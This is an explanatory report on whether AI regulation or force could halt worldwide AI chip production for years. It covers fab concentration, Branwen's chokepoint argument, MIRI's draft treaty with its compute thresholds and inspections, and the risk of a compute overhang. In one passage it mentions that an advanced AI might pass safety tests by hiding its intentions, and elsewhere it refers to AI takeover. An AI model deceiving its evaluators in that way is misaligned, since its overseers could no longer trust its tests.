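# Could regulation of AI lead to a worldwide halt in AI chip production, and could such a halt last?

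## Why stopping chip production is seen as a way to stop AI

Modern AI systems run on specialised processors that only a handful of factories can make. Some people who want to stop AI development have therefore proposed halting production at those factories, arguing that nobody could train much stronger systems without new chips. Others fear such a halt because it might never end, whether it began with a law, a war or a collapse.

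An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve. The calculation this takes is called compute, and researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. According to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide by PauseAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, OpenAI trained GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips at about $10,000 each, or about $250 million of hardware for a model that is now old. Stopping chip production appeals to people as a way to stop AI because chips have to be made in a factory, while anyone can copy a program at almost no cost and send it across a border in seconds.

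### How an AI chip comes into being

Nvidia and its rivals AMD and Google design AI chips but leave the manufacturing to other companies. Design alone is a large undertaking. According to *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012, since updated), an essay by the pseudonymous Gwern Branwen, hundreds of engineers spent five years on Intel's Pentium 4, a processor with 42 million transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating). By 2012, a consultant put the cost of designing one complex next-generation chip at $200 million to $500 million.

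The finished design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, owns the fabs that make most advanced AI chips. A fab's machines build up the circuit layer by layer in hundreds of steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the chip worthless. Manufacturers therefore watch their yield, the share of chips that work. Sony sold its PlayStation 3 with seven working cores out of eight because too few processors came out without a fault. The industry labels each generation of the process in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process with finer features. The leading edge, the most advanced process in commercial use, is now 2 nanometres.

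In lithography, a machine projects light through a series of optics to draw the chip's pattern on the wafer. The best AI chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to PauseAI, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which cost around $200 million each. ASML depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, which probably has no substitute. Japanese companies dominate the supply of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats the wafer. China's lithography company, SMEE, was still several generations behind, at 28 nanometres, when PauseAI compiled its guide.

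AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, because a fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. This memory is made of chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Three companies make the current kinds: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They use ASML's machines too. Market shares for this memory alone are hard to find, but the same three companies dominate the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. According to figures from the market researcher TrendForce, reported by UDN in *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, Samsung had 37.8% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, which leaves about 13% for all other companies. In the last step, called packaging, TSMC or a specialist such as Taiwan's ASE joins the processor and memory on a common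 base.

TSMC's position in this chain has grown stronger with the AI boom. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported TrendForce's estimate that the company's share of the world's contract chip manufacturing rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it had reached 72.5%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the largest Chinese manufacturer. The ten biggest firms together took 96.5%. Counterpoint Research, which counts a little differently, has TSMC at 75% for the third quarter, as Lahiri reported in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*

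These percentages measure revenue from all kinds of contract work, including chips for cars and washing machines, and they exclude chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. For chips at 7 nanometres or finer, which include modern AI chips, PauseAI puts TSMC's share at roughly 90%. That figure is older and comes from campaigners, but it is consistent with the others. Other companies can also work at the leading edge. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of the year, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. If TSMC stopped production, the world would lose most of its supply of AI chips, but Intel, Samsung and SMIC could still make advanced chips.

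### Why so few companies make them

The usual explanation begins with Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, which is the claim that the cost of chip-making equipment, and therefore of a fab, doubles every few years. People who cite the law disagree on the rate. Branwen quotes one writer of the early 2000s who gives three years and another who gives four, and the second pointed out that the law had already failed. If costs had doubled every four years, a fab would have cost $10 billion by 2003, but the actual price was about $2 billion.

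Branwen's own list of prices implies that fab costs grow more slowly, and that slower rate has held up rather well. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, so the cost doubled about every seven years, without correcting for inflation. TSMC's plant for its "1-nanometre" generation, due in 2028, will cost more than $32 billion, which still gives a doubling time of about seven years. PauseAI's range of $10 billion to $20 billion for a modern fab is consistent with this trend for a plant somewhat behind the newest.

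The high price of a fab leads to a near-monopoly when few companies can spread it over enough chips. TSMC had sales of $122.54 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce figures reported by Focus Taiwan, so a $32 billion fab costs it about a quarter of one year's sales. Samsung's contract business sold $12.63 billion, so the same fab would cost it two and a half years' sales. Samsung can pay out of its large memory revenue, and Intel has its own processors to sell, but a newcomer has neither. Low wages give a poor country little advantage, because labour made up only about 16% of costs in older American fabs and below 10% in newer ones, according to a 2005 study cited by Branwen.

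Experience curves push the same way. In many industries the cost of a unit falls by a constant fraction each time the total number ever made doubles. If the first unit costs c₁, then after Q units the cost is

c(Q) = c₁ · Q^(−b),

where b measures how steep the curve is. With b = 0.32, every doubling of cumulative output takes 20% off the unit cost. A rival that has made only an eighth as many chips as the leader lies three doublings behind, and pays nearly twice as much per chip (1/0.8³ ≈ 1.95). These values only illustrate the formula, but Nagy and colleagues found such curves across some sixty technologies in a 2013 study that Branwen cites.

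Practice improves quality as well as price. Branwen retells a case from the 1940s, when engineers building an early computer at Princeton had to choose between premium vacuum tubes and a cheap mass-market model, the 6J6. They ran eighty 6J6s on a vibrating plate for three thousand hours, and six failed. The 6J6, the type made in the largest numbers, was more reliable than more expensive tubes sold as long-lasting.

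Branwen thinks that if governments restricted the big fabs, production would not simply move to many small ones, because small fabs would lose both scale and experience, and their chips would be so expensive that the move would itself slow progress. The industry's history supports him to a point, since about twenty manufacturers worked at 130 nanometres, five at 22 or 20, and three have now reached 2. But his argument is about commercial production, and a government that wanted chips for its army might accept costs that would bankrupt a company.

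### From Berglas's moratorium to Branwen's argument

In writings from 2009 to 2012, the computer scientist Anthony Berglas proposed that governments outlaw chips to "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power". He thought that once the field came close to true artificial intelligence, a small team of clever programmers anywhere might achieve it, and no law could prevent this. Making chips, however, requires large investments, many kinds of specialist and extremely precise machinery. He cited nuclear fuel as a precedent, since a bomb is relatively easy to build once someone has plutonium, and controls on plutonium have worked tolerably well.

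Berglas also believed that computers as powerful as a human brain were very near, so a ban on new chips would not be enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that matches people across most kinds of task), report that he wanted to reduce the power of new processors and destroy the existing ones. A footnote adds that Berglas had since told them he no longer thought it possible to restrict hardware effectively, or to prevent AGI in any other way, but it gives no reasons. Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected all such proposals on the separate ground that nobody has ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology of this kind. This objection concerns political will and persistence, and leaves open whether the factories are a weak point.

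Branwen took up precisely that question. He came across Berglas's remarks only after he had written his essay, and his reasoning is a good deal more explicit. It concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The pace of Moore's law affects which kinds of software people can create, AI in particular.
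2. The semiconductor industry is extremely centralised in physical terms.
3. Its central facilities are highly vulnerable, though to states and not to small groups such as terrorists.
4. Therefore anyone who can affect these facilities can steer Moore's law.

Branwen wanted to slow whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it as a program, rather than AI of the present kind. Estimates of the computing speed emulation needs ranged from 10^18 operations a second, if a coarse model of the brain's networks is enough, to 10^43, if single molecules must be simulated. AI written from scratch might need far less, since a good algorithm could do without much of what evolution put into the brain. Slower chips would therefore delay emulation more than they delayed AI, and Branwen presented chip regulation as a way to make it more likely that AI came first. People who now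 cite the fabs as a means of stopping AI use his argument for the opposite purpose. He asked only whether such regulation was feasible and did not recommend it, noting that slower economic growth leads to deaths and saying that he could not make the case for accepting them.

Premise 1 is stronger in 2026 than when Branwen wrote, because AI itself turned out to need vast amounts of compute, though his argument did not build on this. TSMC's sales reflect that need. Toyo Keizai, in *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣*, reports that high-performance computing, the category that contains AI chips, made up 68% of the company's sales in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 21% for smartphones. The premise's weak spot is algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same capability from less compute and would not be directly affected by a halt in chip production.

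Premise 2 is also stronger now. Branwen called the industry amazingly centralised when up to fourteen companies made most of the world's chips. One company, TSMC, now has nearly three quarters of the contract chipmaking market. But production is spreading geographically. TSMC already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, as Lahiri notes, and has committed $265 billion to manufacturing in the United States. It has about twenty fabs under construction around the world.

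Premise 3 is less clear-cut than it was. Branwen observed that every leading fab was in the United States or an allied country, within easy reach of American air bases, and he expected mainland China to become an exception eventually. This has begun to happen. By 2024 the Chinese company SMIC was producing 7-nanometre AI chips without any EUV machines, though at low yields. Fabs are still fragile, and accidents at single plants have moved world prices. They are also still hard to hide, as Branwen pointed out, because they are large and need a lot of power and water. States now also have a gentler option than force, because the Dutch government decides who may import ASML's machines. ASML, a single supplier, is arguably the industry's most vulnerable point today.

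The conclusion does not quite follow, even if all three premises are true. To steer Moore's law permanently, someone would have to keep intervening at the fabs, because otherwise the industry would rebuild. Branwen expected companies to recover within years from attacks limited to one country and its neighbours. His argument therefore supports the claim that a state or coalition could interrupt chip production, but gives much less indication of how long the interruption would last.

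### What counts as a production halt

Berglas's proposal is ambiguous in a way that recurs in later debate. He proposed "a moratorium on producing faster computers", and in the next sentence he wanted to make it illegal to build the chips. The first rule would let factories keep making today's processors indefinitely, while the second would stop production. Branwen distinguished more clearly between attacks on future improvement and attacks on present capacity. If all research ended, prices would soon level off, but production would continue. If the fabs disappeared and research continued, the knowledge would be of little use, because people could make chips only by hand and in small numbers.

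In this report, a production halt means that nobody anywhere is making new AI chips in quantity, whether because of a treaty, a war or any other cause. A stop in one country or alliance does not count. During a halt, a laboratory could still make a few dozen samples, and chips already in data centres could keep running. A lasting halt is one that continues for more than ten years with no fixed end.

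| Measure | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Training above a set amount of compute | Chip production and smaller runs |
| Pause | Some activity, until a set date or a stated condition | Everything else, and later the activity itself |
| Export controls | Sales of chips or machines to certain buyers | Production, and sales to other buyers |
| Cap on chip performance | Chips above a set speed or density | Permitted chips, in any number |
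| Production halt | New AI chips in quantity, worldwide | Use of the chips that exist |

Most actual proposals fall in the upper rows. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) calls for hard limits on the computation anyone may use to train and run neural networks, which would leave every fab open. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which an essay in TIME criticized as too timid. A production halt can also be a pause if the parties fix in advance when the factories reopen, because "halt" describes what has stopped and "pause" describes how the stop ends.

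Export controls are the only measure in the table that governments already apply to advanced chips on a large scale, and they have not reduced world output. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands keep EUV machines from China, yet SMIC's quarterly sales hit another record in the third quarter of 2026, helped by domestic demand and by customers who moved orders away from foreign suppliers. Such controls change who makes and gets the chips. They may make a later halt harder, to the extent that they push China to build an industry that no foreign government can shut down.

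Four cases test the definition.

Suppose first that governments freeze chip performance but let production continue. *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* (Burns, 2024) proposes a similar measure, a limit on how densely manufacturers may pack transistors, though Burns is concerned with energy and heat. Such a cap would restrict AI much less than a halt in production, because a developer who needs ten times the compute for a training run can buy ten times as many chips. At the prices PauseAI gives, ten GPT-4 clusters would cost $2.5 billion, which a large technology company could easily afford. Running so many chips together loses some efficiency and raises the power bill, but the world's stock of compute would still grow every year as long as factories made more chips than wore out.

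In another arrangement, the fabs run at full speed and every new chip goes straight to a site under international monitoring. A draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants the race to superintelligence stopped, relies on this sort of monitoring. Chip production continues under this arrangement, however strict the inspectors are, so it is not a halt. If the agreement broke down after ten years, the owners of those sites would have far more usable chips than at the start, whereas a ten-year halt would have left them with fewer, older chips.

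If one country stays outside a halt, whether the halt is complete depends on whether that country has advanced fabs. A country without them can refuse every treaty and the halt is still complete, because a halt is defined by what is produced, not by who has signed. If China stays outside, there is no halt under this definition, though the world's supply of new AI chips would still fall steeply, because China's SMIC has only about 5% of the contract chipmaking market, much of it in older kinds of chip. That might be close enough to a halt for a reader concerned with the next few years, but over a decade China would have strong reasons to expand production and no competitors left.

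Finally, factories might stop making AI chips but continue making phone chips. This would still be a production halt, and probably the least painful kind for governments, though it would be expensive. TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026 came to $46.7 billion, of which high-performance computing brought in almost $32 billion, and AI chips make up much of that category. But the two kinds of chip are hard to tell apart. Burns recalls that the graphics processor began as a part for video games and found its use in AI later. A rule based on nanometres would fail as well, because the American company Groq has built AI chips on a 14-nanometre process that the industry regards as outdated. The fabs would also stay open, with their EUV machines running and their engineers in practice, and could return to AI chips as soon as the rule lapsed. A halt that closed the fabs altogether would cost far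 more and take much longer to undo.

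## How AI regulation could turn into a production halt

As of October 2026, no law anywhere appears to limit how many AI chips a factory may make, and no such law seems due to take effect by December. Export controls decide who may buy chips and chip-making machines, while laws such as the EU's AI Act govern how companies develop and use AI systems. A factory with lawful customers may make as many chips as it can sell. Regulation could therefore halt production only through new rules. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a detailed example of what such rules might look like.

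*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed agreement with commentary, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 condenses it. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, by which they mean AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build it safely. They think learning how could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections, and either government could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement, and they call their numbers guesses.

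They also want the fabs to stay open. Their draft could therefore stop production only as a side effect or a fallback, which makes it a fairer test of where AI regulation might lead than a text written to close factories.

### What the draft requires

| Article | What states would have to do | Effect on chip production |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Report training runs above 10^22 FLOP for approval and prohibit those above 10^24 | Removes one large source of demand |
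| V | Move clusters above 16 H100-equivalents to monitored sites | Limits where buyers can install new chips in number |
| VI | Monitor chip plants, and stop production where monitoring is not in place | Makes production depend on inspection |
| VII | Let inspectors check what chips are doing, and switch off chips they cannot check | Makes chips less useful to some buyers |
| VIII | Restrict research on better AI chips and on ways of making them | Freezes the technology |
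| XIV and XV | Attend a review every three years, and give 12 months' notice before leaving | Takes chip-making machines from states that leave |

One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Owners of larger clusters would keep their property, and big data centres could stay where they are if inspectors had access. Smaller clusters might have to move into a shared building, and their owners would use them over the internet, much as cloud customers already do.

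Most present uses of AI could continue. Companies could keep running existing models, and the Technical Body could grant exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine. To make sure nobody was secretly training a new model, inspectors might require slow cables between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Fabs would still have customers, since people using existing models would need chips and replacements for those that wear out.

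The time a training run takes follows from a simple formula:

t = C / (n · r · u),

where C is the size of the run in FLOP, n the number of chips, r the speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u the share of that speed that the run achieves in practice. An H100 manages about 10^15 FLOP per second. Sixteen of them at 40% use therefore perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, and need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues arrive at 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% use and a less precise number format in which the H100 runs twice as fast.

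On either calculation, someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could cross the reporting threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the prohibited level. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach that level in under three hours. The agreement therefore depends mainly on having inspectors at the large sites.

The upper threshold is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and GPT-4 took more than 10^25. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Their owners could keep using them but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms.

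Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Nobody has shown that seventeen would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen partly because authorities would struggle to find smaller clusters, and they mention eight as a possible later limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same thresholds. It is on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. According to a note in the draft, sixteen is twice the number that Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in the book.

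### How production could stop under the draft

Under Article VI, a plant where monitoring is not in place must stop making AI chips and may resume only when the Technical Body declares the monitoring acceptable. This reverses the usual burden in regulation, where a factory can operate until an authority finds a fault. The monitoring would cover the processor, the high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly. A failure to agree on inspections at the memory plants, for example, could hold up finished chips even if inspectors were satisfied with every other plant.

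The veto makes this more serious. The Technical Body must declare that monitoring is acceptable, so on a literal reading either the United States or China could block the declaration and keep a plant shut. Such a dispute would most likely arise over Taiwan. Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan would accept inspections without signing, as it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But China could refuse to approve the arrangements for TSMC, and the United States could respond by refusing to approve those for SMIC. Together, the two refusals would bring the world close to a production halt, even if neither government wanted one.

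This outcome is unlikely while both governments want chips, and they would presumably settle the inspection rules for the main plants before signing. It would become more likely in a later dispute if one government cared more about denying chips to the other than about getting its own. The treaty that accompanies If Anyone Builds It largely avoids this problem because its council has fifteen members and decides most matters by majority.

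Article VI also lets the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year. The cap is meant to lengthen breakout time, which is how long a state that breaks an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. A country that leaves with a large stock of chips can start training at once. The article says the cap should allow for replacing old chips and a modest expansion, which still means a lot of production. If chips last five years, their owners must replace a fifth of them every year just to keep the stock constant. Only a cap close to zero would halt production, and that would contradict the article's allowance for replacement and expansion.

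Scher and colleagues discuss a complete ban on new AI chips as an alternative in case monitoring chips or preventing smuggling proved infeasible. They see an advantage in decommissioning both the existing chips and the supply chain, because a state that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They reject a ban for now because they believe that inspectors can track chips and that the longer breakout time is not clearly worth the loss. This objection rests on feasibility and trade-offs, so it could change if inspections failed.

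The research rules in Article VIII cover the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and advances in making them, but would not close any factory. The Technical Body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. One reason for restricting it is that a data centre with more efficient chips draws less power and is easier to hide. Another is that monitoring works only while advanced chips are so hard to make that few companies can make them.

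A freeze at today's leading edge would still change the industry. Phone chips and AI chips depend on the same manufacturing processes, so a ban on better processes would probably slow improvement in both. Manufacturers would have little reason to build $32 billion fabs for a new generation, but they could run their existing ones for years at low cost. The freeze would therefore shrink the equipment business, especially ASML's, well before it threatened the supply of today's chips. If it lasted long enough, there might be nobody left who could build new machines or, eventually, repair the old ones.

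Leaving the agreement would remove production capacity too. A state would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment during its 12 months' notice. If South Korea left and complied, the world would lose most of its capacity to make high-bandwidth memory. But a government angry enough to leave might well refuse, and would then face the sanctions and, as a last resort, the military action that Article XII permits.

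### Three routes to an indefinite ban

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised an online debate about pausing AI. Matthew Barnett's contribution, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023), dealt with the possibility that a pause would never end. He put the chance at between 10% and 50% that society would impose legal restrictions on the development of advanced AI that met two conditions:

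- They would prevent advanced AI from spreading for more than ten years beyond the date at which it would have spread without regulation.
- They would have no fixed, predictable expiry date, though they need not last forever.

He used "advanced AI" to mean systems that can automate nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per equivalent hour of human thought.

Barnett's estimate concerns the arrival of a certain kind of AI, which governments could delay for ten years while every fab stayed open. It compares the real world with an imagined one without regulation, so nobody could check it directly, even in hindsight. Barnett cited historical examples and a shift in opinion towards stricter rules, but gave no calculation. If his range is right, the chance of a lasting production halt through regulation should be considerably lower, since halting production is only one of several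 ways to delay AI, and among the most expensive.

He described three ways in which an indefinite ban could come about.

Governments that feared AI in general could ban chip production by law, as many have banned human cloning. Some campaigners want such a ban. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on an online forum, calls hardware "the only physical choke point" because nobody can control the spread of data, papers and code. An explicit ban is the most direct way for regulation to halt production, but also the one that chipmakers and their governments would anticipate.

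Governments could also begin with a temporary pause and keep extending it, as happened with Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in a 2026 paper that a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban. MIRI's draft agreement would not need extending, because its duration is unlimited. The parties could change the rules at a review conference every three years, but the agreement would stay in force if they failed to agree.

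Governments could also leave an activity legal but regulate it so strictly that hardly anyone can do it. Barnett's example is American nuclear power, whose capacity has barely grown since 1990. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a blogger's review of the debate, adds drug approval and housing in San Francisco, and suggests that regulation tends to fail by preventing good things along with bad ones.

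Article VI of MIRI's draft comes closest to this third pattern, because chip production would be legal but would depend on an approval that might not come. Article IV similarly requires written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector for a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so either inspector can block the run by not signing. Under the companion treaty, 30 days of silence counts as approval, though its agency may extend the period as often as it likes.

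The comparison with nuclear power is weaker evidence for a production halt than it may seem. American rules made new nuclear plants very hard to build, but capacity stayed flat because existing plants kept generating electricity. The equivalent for chips would be that nobody opened a new fab and TSMC's present ones ran for decades. Unbuilt plants have far fewer defenders than existing ones, whose owners have money, employees and customers to help defend them. Strict regulation is therefore more likely to stop the chip industry from expanding than to shut it down, unless something else pushes regulators further.

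### Why limits on training might spread to chip production

Points made by several writers combine into an argument that regulation could escalate into a production halt. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on compute allows increasingly powerful models, so regulators have to lower it. The lower limit covers more hardware, until it becomes cheaper to stop making chips than to monitor them all. By then nobody dares to lift the restrictions, because no test can prove an AI system safe and because lifting them would release years of accumulated capacity at once.

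**Falling thresholds.** Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. To keep the same level of protection, the limit on unmonitored clusters would then have to fall at the same rate. Starting from sixteen H100-equivalents, it would be

n(t) = 16 / 3^t

after t years. It would reach a single H100 after about two and a half years. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach an ordinary home computer after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, and think that any system of verification short of a draconian one could survive such a trend for only a few years.

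They propose restricting research into algorithms as well, because the thresholds could stay where they are if methods stopped improving. They estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and think that a few hundred of them are critical and that governments could therefore track many of them. Barnett replies that much algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and published ideas, and that stopping it would require worldwide monitoring of what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

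The research ban would probably slow the decline considerably, since most researchers obey the law and need a salary, but it is unlikely to stop it. The draft provides for regular tests of new models because some progress might continue despite the ban, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an approach to AI that needed little compute would defeat their plan. With the ban, pressure on the thresholds would build more slowly than the formula implies, but an unexpected discovery could add several years' worth at once.

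Regulation could extend to more hardware as training a dangerous model takes less computing power. Astral Codex Ten argues that regulators can perhaps control supercomputers, but once someone can train a dangerous model on a laptop, regulators must ban all computing, push people back to ever older machines, or accept that AI will arrive. Barnett estimated in 2023 that 10^24 FLOP cost only about $1 million, so a small company could already afford to reach the prohibited level.

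The draft excludes household devices, and a few old games consoles would not match the computing power of sixteen H100s anyway. The rules for changing the limit also offer some protection. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could lower it alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Escalation would thus require a series of deliberate decisions by two governments with large technology industries.

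Citizens might also refuse to go along. *Pause For Thought* points out that many people dislike AI enough to support a ban but would stop supporting it when it affected their laptops or gaming computers, so a treaty would probably fail before it turned into a dictatorship. It adds, though, that people a century ago would have been just as sceptical that California could nearly stop building houses. If the prediction is right, falling thresholds are as likely to break an agreement as to extend it to the fabs.

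The step from monitoring chips to stopping their production is the only one that concerns chip production directly, and the argument is weakest here. Chips are harder to find in smaller clusters. In Scher and colleagues' timetable, authorities would register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by the tenth day and clusters of 100 by the hundredth. Clusters of sixteen would take until the second year, although Article V allows only 120 days for all of them. The entry for single H100s is "Never", so inspectors could not enforce the limit if it ever fell that far.

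Closing the fabs would not solve this problem, however, because the missing chips already exist. A production halt would prevent more chips from going missing, and the old ones would wear out, but the search would have to continue until then. Inspectors would also still have to visit the fabs to make sure that a plant licensed for phone chips was not making AI chips.

Monitoring production is comparatively easy. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. They also say that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, although designers might disguise these features once a rule depended on them. Stopping production would cost TSMC alone a large part of the $32 billion it now earns in a quarter from high-performance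 computing, far more than any plausible team of inspectors would cost.

Better monitoring technology may even require fabs to stay open. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure mechanisms built into chips for remote inspection could be ready after two to five years of development. Governments could retrofit some old chips but would need fabs to replace the rest. Regulators would then have good reason to keep production going, at least until those chips had been replaced.

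The claim is most likely to be true if large numbers of new chips are smuggled away between the factory and the data centre. Each year of production would then add to the stock that nobody could find, and governments would find the fallback of a complete ban more attractive. Their decision would depend more on how much they feared the missing chips than on the cost of inspectors.

A pause in training can create a compute overhang. Unused capacity to train stronger models builds up during the pause, and developers can use it all at once when the pause ends. Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year (a rate chosen only for illustration) and that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After a three-year pause that affected only training, developers could make a jump equivalent to having 2³ · 3³ = 216 times as much compute as before. Many people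 think a sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual progress, which lets researchers find and correct faults in weaker systems first.

Barnett thinks that society would foresee the jump and keep prolonging the pause, or lift it only very slowly. Each extension would make the next decision harder. Fear of the jump also gives regulators a better reason to stop the fabs than the cost of monitoring does. If they halted production for those three years, the chips' share of the jump would disappear, leaving a factor of 27 from algorithms. If they also stopped research on algorithms, there would be hardly any jump at all. Some advocates of a pause reply to Bostrom that a pause which lets compute and algorithms pile up has failed, and that a real one would stop both.

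The draft takes a middle course by capping production and restricting research. It would let the Technical Body raise the thresholds in small steps, so that developers could not use all the accumulated capacity at once. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, doubted that governments could lift one so gradually, because countries outside it would be catching up and voters would demand a quick end. Her objection is strong against a pause by a few countries, but much weaker if the agreement covers everyone who can make or buy chips in quantity.

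Some supporters of a pause don't think it has to include hardware. *We're not ready* says an American moratorium on the largest training runs would probably be welcome even if it did nothing to slow chip production or algorithmic progress. A government that accepted this view would not need to restrict chip fabs, but the overhang would grow.

Barnett argues that if companies have to prove an AI system safe before a ban ends, they may not manage it for decades or even centuries. The worry is that an advanced AI could pass a safety test by hiding its intentions.

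Few advocates ask for proof in this strict sense. *We're not ready* refers to a convincing, science-backed way to bound the risks. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions could end once alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has had several years of success and experts agree that its methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build the technology. People could in principle meet these conditions.

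These conditions are still demanding, and Scher and colleagues make them harder to meet by arguing that humanity will get only one chance to test its methods on an AI powerful enough to take over. If they are right, success with weaker systems can never quite settle whether the methods will work on that AI, and a cautious official could always ask for more evidence. World leaders might also add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power, and each would give somebody a new reason to wait.

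David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in the debate, expects a more gradual end. In his comments on Barnett's essay, he suggested that governments could permit particular kinds of AI once experts considered them safe, while still restricting the rest. This would suit the chip industry, since the permitted systems would need chips. Manheim later wrote, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He was still not convinced that a policy would last indefinitely once people agreed it had become irrelevant.

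Other advocates also expect a pause to end by worldwide consensus, once people either think AI is safe or decide to accept the risk. This is plausible if all sides regard the pause as a burden, but even a broad consensus could leave out a government whose agreement is required. A majority of the council could relax the thresholds under the companion treaty, but under MIRI's draft either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place. A government that was behind in the AI race when the pause began might have little reason to let the race resume.

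## A halt imposed by force

A government that never joins an agreement, or leaves it, can keep making chips unless somebody stops it. Members might use force to uphold the agreement. Even without an agreement, a state might attack a rival's AI project, and a war over something else could destroy chip fabs.

### Force to uphold an agreement

In his 2023 TIME essay, which criticised the six-month pause as too timid, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, enforced by air strikes if necessary. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, he wrote that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it. Striking a data centre would destroy existing chips but would not stop anyone from making new ones.

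Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement turns this idea into legal text. If there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to, any member may take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These range from cyber operations to the seizure or destruction of hardware. They can be directed at members, at states that never joined and at states that have left. The article sets several limits:

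- The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first.
- The attacker must keep harm to civilians low where practical, and may not use the action to take territory, change a government or extract resources.
- It must publish a statement, as soon as security permits, that explains what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop.
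- It must stop when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the other side has verifiably given up or destroyed the hardware, or when it decides for itself that the threat has passed.

Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds an action unjustified, it can call for sanctions or require the attacker to give up AI hardware. MIRI presents force as a last resort, and the rest of the text tries to prevent war through inspections, a dispute procedure and an orderly way to leave.

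The review would restrain small members more than large ones, because the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, but the most likely target is a country outside the agreement. The legal basis is also weak. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Scher and colleagues therefore add that self-defence against superintelligence may have to be pre-emptive, a reading many governments would dispute.

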